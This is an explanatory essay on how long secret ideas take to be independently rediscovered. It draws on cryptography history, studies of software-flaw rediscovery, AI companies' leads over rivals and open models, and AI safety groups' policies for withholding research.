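Switching to another company's model may not make ideas much more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested more general creative ideas, found that models from different providers gave similar answers. But *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Ulrich, 2026), which tested ideas for consumer products, found that newer models were more varied than older ones, though still less varied than people. Pooling ideas from several vendors' models, or telling a model to adopt different personas, made the ideas almost as varied as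 people's. So some of the repetition probably comes from people asking similar questions in similar ways.

### Does AI raise the rate for every idea?

AI models probably raise the rediscovery rate a great deal for questions that people have already posed. Anyone with a subscription can try a model on a known open problem, and Ananth says this is now the first thing people do when someone mentions one. A new model also becomes available to everyone at once, so if it is the missing piece for a problem that people have tried to solve for years, several groups may solve it in the month after the release.

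AI models may do less to speed the rediscovery of ideas that answer a question nobody has asked. In the cryptography case, people supplied the question. When models choose their own questions, they favour combinations of existing work, so the rate of rediscovery may rise for those combinations but hardly at all for stranger ideas. The rate for stranger ideas could even fall if researchers spend more time on what the models suggest. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of 41 million papers in which AI tools made individual scientists more productive but reduced the range of topics that science explored.

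This limit may not last. Models are becoming more varied, and a company can generate millions of ideas cheaply and keep the unusual ones. But it must still work out which are good. Ragavan could check a proof by reading it, and later used AI to produce a version that a computer could verify. Checking a new training method requires training a model, and a large one if the method works only at scale. The rediscovery rate for many capability ideas may therefore depend more on who has the chips to test them than on who can think of them.

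## How long have secret ideas stayed undiscovered outside AI?

For some secret ideas outside AI, records date both the original discovery and the independent rediscovery. These cases are the closest we have to a direct test of how long rediscovery takes. Some of the best-documented ones come from cryptography, where secrecy is normal.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought this was unavoidable, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line, then subtract it to hear the speaker. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise.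 Ellis realised that secrecy was possible without a shared key if the receiver took part in the encryption. He proved that this could work for written messages too, although his proof relied on impossibly large tables.

Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, gave a practical method. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product, N. The sender turns a message M into

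C = M^N mod N,

which is the remainder after dividing M^N by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can easily recover M. An eavesdropper has to find the factors of N, which takes far too long if N is large.

A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public. One chooses a secret number a and the other a secret number b, and they send each other x^a and x^b, again keeping only remainders. Both can then calculate the key, x^(ab), but someone who saw only the two messages can't easily do so.

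Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same key exchange in 1976. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the encryption method now called RSA; Cocks's method is a special case of it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* says experts believe GCHQ's account.

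| Idea | GCHQ report | Open publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Public key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last interval is probably too short, because Ellis says Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up, though he gives no date. The first is too long if we measure it to when outsiders had the idea. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had worked out a different way to agree on a key in public by the autumn of 1974, less than five years after Ellis's report.

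The secrecy also seems to have slowed GCHQ down. Almost four years passed between Ellis's proof and Cocks's method, compared with only ten months in public research between Diffie and Hellman's first paper and RSA. Ellis admits that he was weak in number theory and had to leave the practical side to others, and Cocks didn't join GCHQ until the autumn of 1973. Once Diffie and Hellman had published the problem, any number theorist could try to solve it.

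### Differential cryptanalysis

Outsiders took much longer to find differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for civilian use. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the designers, revealed that the team had known about the method by 1974.

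DES repeatedly combines parts of a message with parts of the key, using an operation called XOR, written ⊕. It gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an attacker gets two messages, a and b, encrypted with the same unknown key k. Then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

so the key drops out, and the attacker knows the difference between the two combined texts. DES next passes the bits through lookup tables. If a table turns a given input difference into one output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict how the difference will travel through the cipher, and use the pairs that fit the prediction to work out parts of the key.

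IBM chose its tables to prevent this. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could give the same output difference, so a predicted path through n tables has a probability of at most about (1/4)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The best differential attack that Coppersmith discusses needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

After talking to the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept its reasons for choosing the tables secret, because they would have revealed the method. Outsiders began to find it in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to attack FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started their own investigation. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Soon after, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* presented it as a new type of attack. Outsiders took about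 14 years to find the method if we count den Boer's work, or 16 years to publish it in full.

Outsiders had hints all that time. The full design of DES was public, and some people worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying the tables. Outsiders also knew that IBM was hiding its reasons, but many suspected it had deliberately weakened the cipher. In fact, IBM had designed DES to resist the secret attack, which made the attack harder to discover by studying DES. A weaker cipher such as FEAL offered a better chance of finding it.

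### Graphite and the German nuclear programme

A nuclear reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found the number low enough to make it a promising moderator. Their colleague Leo Szilard wanted to keep the measurement out of the journals so that Germany would not learn of it. Fermi objected at first but did not publish.

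In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The usual explanation is that their graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Szilard had known to ask manufacturers about such impurities. The German programme relied on heavy water instead, nearly all of it from one plant in Norway that Allied bombers and Norwegian saboteurs attacked. A graphite reactor in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, but the Germans never achieved one.

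We can't tell how much withholding Fermi's measurement delayed the German programme. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and reported it to the army. According to the historian Mark Walker, army officials decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much and that heavy water would do. If so, a German scientist rediscovered the key point within about a year, and his superiors didn't act on it. Fermi's figure might have persuaded them that graphite was worth the money, but a shortage of money and people might still have held the programme back.

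Stopping publication can also alert others to secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on it in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### Which secrets become known?

We can't average these cases to find a typical delay before rediscovery, because we hear about only some secrets. When outsiders rediscover an idea within weeks, the original finders and historians have little reason to mention that it was once secret. An idea that outsiders never rediscover may still be secret.

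Ellis explains that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only when keeping it has no further benefit. That is often after outsiders have found it. If GCHQ has held another idea since 1970 that nobody outside has found, it probably still won't reveal it. The missing cases therefore include the longest waits as well as the shortest, and we don't know which are more common.

A better test would start with everything that one group kept secret, including the items that nobody else found.

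### A stockpile of software flaws

RAND, an American research institute, obtained almost exactly this kind of record for software flaws. Criminals and intelligence agencies can break into computers using flaws that the software's maker has not fixed. Governments that find such a flaw must decide whether to keep it secret for their own use or tell the maker. Some people argue that keeping it secret is pointless if adversaries already have the same flaw.

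Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of one or more flaws. The exploits spanned 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY. For 127 of them, the records showed when BUSBY had found the flaw and whether it had since become public. Many of the flaws had not, so Ablon and Bogart used methods from medical research that account for patients still alive when a study ends.

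A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half before someone else made the flaw public. Half lasted at least five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half. Assuming a constant rate of discovery, which fitted the data reasonably well, the estimated average was 6.9 years. This implies a rediscovery rate of about 0.14 per year.

However, the report is better known for the lower figure of about 5.7 percent of a stockpile found by outsiders each year. An average life of 6.9 years would mean more than 13 percent in the first year. The 5.7 percent is the median of the yearly results for a larger set of exploits, which includes some whose fate was unknown and flaws that vanished when the maker rewrote its code. The average life calculation leaves those out, so it is the better guide to how long a usable secret lasts.

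Even the 6.9-year figure may be too high. The security journalist Boeck objects that nobody can calculate how often two parties find the same flaw without knowing every flaw that everyone holds. BUSBY's records could show only when a flaw became public, so an exploit would still count as undiscovered if an intelligence agency had found the flaw and kept it secret.

Ablon and Bogart also looked for signs that a flaw would stay secret for a long time, such as its type or the kind of system it affected. They found nothing statistically significant, though with so few exploits they could easily have missed a real difference. Flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. That average comes from only a few flaws, but one possible reason for it is that the seller also knows the secret and may pass it on.

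### Why another study found more rediscovery

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 serious flaws that people had reported to the makers of four products. Overall, 12.7 percent had a second, independent report.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |

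These figures correct the study's first version, which had counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system generated, as well as repeat reports from the same person. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier acknowledged the mistake and withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's secret flaws other people would find.

The 12.7 percent and the 13 percent implied by RAND's average life cover very different periods, though the figures are close. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it came before the maker released a fix, since after that nobody has much reason to report the flaw. A fix may take only a week for some open-source projects. In Chrome, 6.9 percent of the flaws had a second report within a month of the first. If that pace had continued, the mean wait for a second report would have been about 14 months, compared with nearly seven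 years for BUSBY's exploits.

It probably would not have continued, because people find the easy flaws first. Some of the quick second reports may also not have been fully independent. Herr and colleagues suggest that Chrome's relatively open records might have drawn attention to similar bugs.

The two studies also cover different people. People who report flaws for a reward often search the same popular products with the same automatic tools. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws that would stay secret, and Ablon and Bogart think such groups look for different flaws in different ways. Herr and Ablon (2017) presented their findings in the same conference session, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, and one of its main points was that the choice of time interval can greatly change the result.

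Both studies miss some rediscoveries. In 2014, within days of each other, a Google researcher and a Finnish company found Heartbleed, a severe flaw that had been in OpenSSL for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so this well-known double discovery is missing from Herr and colleagues' count.

More valuable flaws do not necessarily attract more finders. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1 percent in the next category. Protein structures showed the opposite pattern. A structural biologist can choose a valuable protein in advance, but someone searching for flaws can't choose to find a severe one, and severe flaws may be harder to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the probability of rediscovery to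 measure how difficult a flaw is to find.

### Now that AI searches for flaws

All these flaws date from 2017 or earlier, when people searched by hand or with older automatic tools. AI systems now search too, and no one appears to have measured the rediscovery rate since they started. The rate has probably risen, because many people can search the same code with the same model.

Some of BUSBY's secrets may have lasted because few people had the skill to find them. Models with that skill could find such secrets much sooner. But software makers can use the same models to find and fix the easy flaws before release, leaving the harder ones. RAND's estimate of nearly seven years is too old to show which effect is larger.

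In July 2025 Google said that its AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw that only attackers had known about in SQLite, a widely used database program. But Big Sleep had a hint, because Google's security analysts had already seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw in SQLite.

### Scientists cut off by war

Wars have sometimes kept whole scientific communities from reading each other's work. According to a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, described in New Things Under the Sun, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late during the First World War, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent from its pre-war level.

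The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike with each year of the war. The divergence stopped when the war ended, but didn't fully reverse. If most discoveries were about to happen anyway, the two sides might have kept producing similar work. However, titles show only what people were working on, and the war may have given each side different problems to solve. We can't tell from titles whether a particular discovery on one side also occurred on the other.

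The Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians apart for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed. They describe whole areas, such as those Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed in Moscow, where Americans had done far less than the size of their community would suggest. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician was able to help because mathematicians in the Soviet Union had worked a great deal on such problems.

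Some important ideas appeared on both sides of the Iron Curtain. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, published the theory of NP-completeness, which identifies a large class of problems that are all hard if any one of them is. Leonid Levin published much the same theory in Moscow two years later. The question was central to computer science in both countries, whereas apparently few people in America were working on Diaconis's problem.

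Borjas and Doran found that the opening of the Soviet Union did not greatly change how many papers American mathematicians published or how often others cited them. New Things Under the Sun suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may already have reached the West, or that Americans may have found them independently. It proposes checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had an American counterpart. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

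## How long do AI companies keep an advance to themselves?

RAND could measure how long secret software flaws lasted because it had one group's records. No AI company seems to have shared similar records of its training methods, so outsiders can usually date only when a company showed what its new model could do and when a rival's model matched it. The time between those dates is the company's lead. It is a poor measure of how long independent rediscovery takes, because the rival had seen the first model and may have used a different method to match it.

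### GPT-3 and its followers

In May 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier spent much of 2022 tracing how other groups caught up.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, though it did not publish a paper on it for another year. It took 23 months for outside researchers to get a model about as good as GPT-3 that they could download, Meta's OPT-175B. (OPT was about 2 percent less accurate on average over 14 tests, and researchers had to apply for access.)

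The 23-month delay had little to do with ideas, because OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings. Cottier blames the cost of computing power and a shortage of people who had trained such large models. He estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT two years later. Meta produced a trained model in 78 days, then took another four months to publish. So about 16 of the 23 months had passed before Meta's project began.

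Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked insight into how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably language models improve as they grow. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward both companies' work on larger models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the paper from that of rumours beforehand or excitement afterwards.

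Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, another group would have discovered one or the other in about six months. This is one of the few estimates of how long an AI idea would take to be rediscovered, but it is a judgement based on thin evidence. To see how early GPT-3 was, Cottier also estimated when the field would have expected a model of its size. The average trend in training compute gave a date 25 months after GPT-3's publication, but allowing for the largest models running ahead of the average reduced this to two months. A researcher at an AI safety lab suggested about a year. Cottier's weighted average is 11 months, but the estimates differ by up to almost two years.

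Gopher was only partly a response to GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that the Gopher team had started to scale up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave DeepMind more motivation. Without GPT-3, DeepMind would probably still have built something like Gopher, but later.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. If we count from when OpenAI could have published, its lead over DeepMind was about 11 months instead of seven.

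### From Q* to DeepSeek-R1

With reasoning models, OpenAI kept the method itself secret. In November 2023 journalists reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which apparently led to o1. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck counts ten months of secrecy from those reports to o1's release. The secrecy actually lasted longer, since OpenAI's researchers must have had their first results before the press heard of them.

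Some of the methods were already public. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google described how to train a model on its own explanations, using those that led to correct answers. In February 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, and used it to improve a model's mathematics. OpenAI's secret was largely that much more training of this kind would produce a model that reasoned at length and solved far harder problems.

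OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It did not publish the training procedure, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model that November. In January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper on the method.

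| Event | Date | Months since Q* reports | Months since o1 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports of Q* | Nov 2023 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI previews o1 | Sep 2024 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek previews R1 | Nov 2024 | 12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek releases R1 | Jan 2025 | 14 | 4 |

OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek was therefore at least 14 months from internal discovery, but only four from public demonstration. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic needed only those two weeks once it knew the method worked, although no rival had released it in the previous ten months.

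The ten months alone are weak evidence that the idea was hard to find. If other groups find an idea at an average rate of one a year, there is a 43 percent chance that none will find it in ten months. At two a year, the chance is still 19 percent. A rival could also have found the method and kept quiet. But a constant rate does not explain why several companies released reasoning models in the few months after o1. At least some of them probably reproduced the advance because they knew it was possible, a process called prompted replication.

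It is hard to say how far this applies to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had its reinforcement-learning algorithm seven months before o1 appeared, so it did not get that from OpenAI. It may already have been working on long chains of reasoning too. But if Anthropic needed only two weeks, DeepSeek had time between September and November to do all of that work after seeing o1.

Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. This account is second-hand, but structural biologists also overestimated their rivals.

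### Did the follower find the same idea?

R1 performed about as well as o1 on several tests, but outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek had found OpenAI's method, because OpenAI has not published a full account of it. Estimates of computing power do not settle the question either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. But nearly all of o1's total is the operations assumed for training the ordinary language model that OpenAI started from, so the difference reveals little about how either company taught its model to reason.

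AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, makes a better comparison because both DeepMind and its academic rivals eventually published. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. According to Epoch AI, the team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or the improvements to training. The two papers came out on the same day in July 2021. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of how closely predictions match real proteins, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90, so the academics had evidently not reproduced every idea that made AlphaFold 2 work.

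Sometimes two companies reach the same result without outsiders learning how. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems. The date of the contest explains why the announcements came so close together, but neither company published enough for outsiders to tell whether they had used the same method. That August, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI did not plan to release its model for months.

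### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, show how quickly capabilities spread beyond the leading companies. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture. According to Interconnects, the lag on Epoch's general index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1, but such comparisons test models in simple, standard setups, without the coding software that companies train their models to use.

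A short lag does not mean that open developers will soon match today's best performance. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score. The open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 after 3.4 months. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not show how long an open model would take to get from 51 to 60.

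These lags are also measured from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time between finishing the model and releasing it. OpenAI completed the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck. He thinks competition has since shortened such delays. Anthropic, for instance, published test results for Mythos a month after it began to use the model internally. If a company has a model to itself for three months before release, and open developers match it four months after release, the open developers are seven months behind.

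Open models can lag closed ones by four months without each new idea taking four months to spread. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, so an open developer that started only when the closed model appeared would have one month to work out how to build it. More likely, open developers already know most of the methods and train their models at about the same time as the leaders. Some ideas may have spread within days, while others may not have spread at all and open developers made up for them with extra data or a different trick.

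### Distillation and hiring

Many developers of open models have far less computing power than their rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI finds that the best-supported explanation for how such companies keep up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

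DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, by training smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's worked answers. On a set of maths competition questions, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. MiniMax alone allegedly collected at least ten million exchanges, which might amount to 25 times as much text as DeepSeek took from R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

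A company that distils a rival's model can match some of its abilities without knowing how the rival produced them. Distillation therefore shortens the measured lag even if no one has rediscovered the method. It also limits what a company gains by keeping a method secret while selling access to the resulting model.

Hiring transfers ideas, but researchers move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, while many academics have joined the richest labs. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

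MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn finished methods from gossip or from other companies' former employees, they would need fewer experiments. Some of the experiments may test other people's ideas, but that also takes a lot of computing power.

### Why ideas leak more easily than models

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, explains why a company finds it harder to guard an idea than a trained model. The model's weights are a very large file, which the company can keep on a few well-protected servers, but an idea may be in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with it. Some important ideas are also very short. Experts at a RAND workshop thought someone could give away an idea like the one behind the Transformer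 in conversation at a party.

More valuable ideas are not generally harder to steal. A company has to tell its engineers about an idea before they can use it, and any of them might talk. Outsiders can also see some ideas by using the product. Anyone who used o1 could see that it reasoned before answering, but a small change to the training procedure may leave no sign in the finished product.

Some leaks are deliberate. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to Delaney and Acharya.

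Brass-Gershovich and colleagues believe that some ideas give a company an advantage for only weeks and that others might do so for years, but they did not try to measure this. A measurement might not apply to someone who withholds an idea altogether. Companies lose secrets partly by using them, when they brief staff, build products and let customers try the results. A researcher who tells nobody her idea takes none of these risks. Her idea would probably stay secret for longer than a company's, because other groups would have to find it without a leak or a demonstration.

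### How far ahead are company insiders?

Buck guessed that a crystal ball would have to see 2.5 months into the future to be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. The median guess among the company staff he asked was similar.

Buck was counting information that would help him make AI safer, and he already hears a good deal from friends at the companies, so this does not show how long a method typically stays secret. He considers algorithms the least important kind of inside information for this purpose, behind knowledge of safety work and of what new models can do. He also doubts that companies have many algorithmic secrets, because open models are so close behind. But he concedes that distillation makes open developers' methods look closer to the companies' than they are.

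One of his examples is the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which DeepMind published in March 2022. They describe a better way to divide computing power between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Cottier estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about them before DeepMind published them.

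Buck does not explain how those companies knew about the laws. If they worked them out for themselves, this was a parallel invention that a search of published papers would miss. DeepMind could have withheld its paper without delaying either of them. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so the two companies may have shared a single discovery, and either could have heard a rumour. Developers without such contacts presumably learned about the laws from DeepMind's paper, so withholding it would have delayed them.

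Buck expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term as competition leads companies to release models sooner. He thinks the advantage could grow again if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it well ahead, since that company would have less reason to release anything quickly.

### What is a secret method worth?

A company with important secrets should get better results than its rivals from the same computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

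log(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + model.

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and C is the computing power used to train it. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures any lasting advantage a particular company has. The last term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much computing power. The equation's measure of performance rose by 2.5 between the two models. More computing power contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The remaining term was negative because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

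Secret methods can still be valuable under this equation. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, so a method that makes training three times as efficient would add 0.79 × log₁₀ 3, or about 0.38, which is enough to raise a score from 50 to 59 percent. Computing power explains most of the difference at the frontier because it grew 5,000-fold, and no single method improves efficiency by nearly as much. Methods and data would explain nearly all the differences between companies if they all had the same number of chips.

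The estimates are also least precise for the companies whose secrets matter most. The developer terms imply that OpenAI gets about ten times as much from its computing power as a typical small developer, but the standard error is so large that the data are consistent with anything from a fifth as much to about 500 times as much. This is partly because the largest companies do not disclose how much computing power they use, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates. When they left out the models with estimated computing power, computing power was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

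Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much computing power such models use while answering. The study therefore leaves out the method behind these models, which was the best-known secret of the period. When the models are included, scale accounts for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remains the largest factor.

The equation would attribute the effects of some secret methods to terms other than the developer term. The developer term is the same for the whole period, so if a company kept a method to itself for six months before everyone else adopted it, the equation would mostly count it as shared progress. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, part of the benefit of a secret method like that would count as a benefit of computing power.

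Methods made a bigger difference to small models. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a low score on the test fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally. Some of those methods clearly did not spread to everyone at once. With the right secret methods, a company could build a given small model with much less computing power than its rivals, though it could not reach the frontier with secret methods alone.

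### Tighter publication rules

In 2022 Cottier was 70 percent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. In March 2023, OpenAI released a report on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons.

Google DeepMind, formed when Google merged its two AI labs in 2023, has also made it harder to publish research. The Financial Times reported the change in April 2025, citing seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considers "strategic" now have to wait six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing, according to an excerpt of the story in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back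 Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

The company held back more than capability ideas. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions research that made Google's models look weak and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

Other companies have moved both toward and away from openness. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Baidu released open models after R1's success, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Meta has wavered. However, a company can release a model's weights without explaining how it trained the model.

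Even if ideas become no easier to find, embargoes will lead to more parallel inventions, with longer gaps between the discoveries, because other groups will have more time to find an idea independently before it is published. Google DeepMind could check how often this happens by counting the embargoed papers whose main idea another group published before the six-month embargo ended.

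## What have AI safety researchers held back, and why?

Some AI safety researchers keep ideas private because they fear that publishing would speed up the development of dangerous AI, not to stay ahead of rivals as AI companies do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Conjecture and Anthropic have publicly explained how they handle this concern.

### MIRI's nondisclosure rule

MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has worked since about 2003 on how to make very capable AI safe. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. He did not say who would make that decision.

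Soares thought it was very hard to predict what a basic insight might lead to, and compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks an upper and a lower bound for each number in a calculation, which keeps errors under control but does not speed anything up. Probability theory was central to finding methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it cannot do this by itself. If MIRI's work turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI would want everyone to have it. If it was more like probability theory, publishing it might help people build more powerful AI. MIRI might not find out which it was for years.

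Concern about advancing capabilities was only part of the reason MIRI withheld research. Its researchers had noticed that they were avoiding ideas whose uses they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares also wanted to avoid spending time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders, few of whom used the theories MIRI had already published.

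He expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get useful criticism. He also acknowledged that others might find a result independently while MIRI was deciding whether to release it, which he counted as a drawback because they would have wasted their effort.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main secret project had "largely failed". The project had looked for a way to build controllable AI without gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's neural networks. Soares was unsure whether to blame the team, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was also secret by default, and MIRI warned that the part it did publish was not representative of the whole.

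Few other groups were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, so the rediscovery rate for MIRI's ideas was probably low. Even so, the secrecy may not have delayed anything, because publishing the ideas might not have helped anyone build more capable AI if they didn't work.

In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its strategy update explaining the change does not mention the nondisclosure rule, and MIRI doesn't appear to have announced an end to the rule since. By the autumn of 2026 Soares was answering questions from members of Congress, according to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The rule may still exist, but MIRI now does less of the research the rule was meant to cover.

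### Conjecture's rules on hazardous information

Connor Leahy and two others founded Conjecture, a London company, in March 2022. Leahy had earlier helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that releases open language models. Its open membership had made dangerous information hard to contain.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives the company's rules word for word. They covered only information that could speed up the development of AI with general, human-like abilities. This included code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. The rules also barred staff from telling outsiders that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a published technique for faster training. Conjecture worried that disclosing this would draw attention to the technique, much as a public demonstration prompts others to try something.

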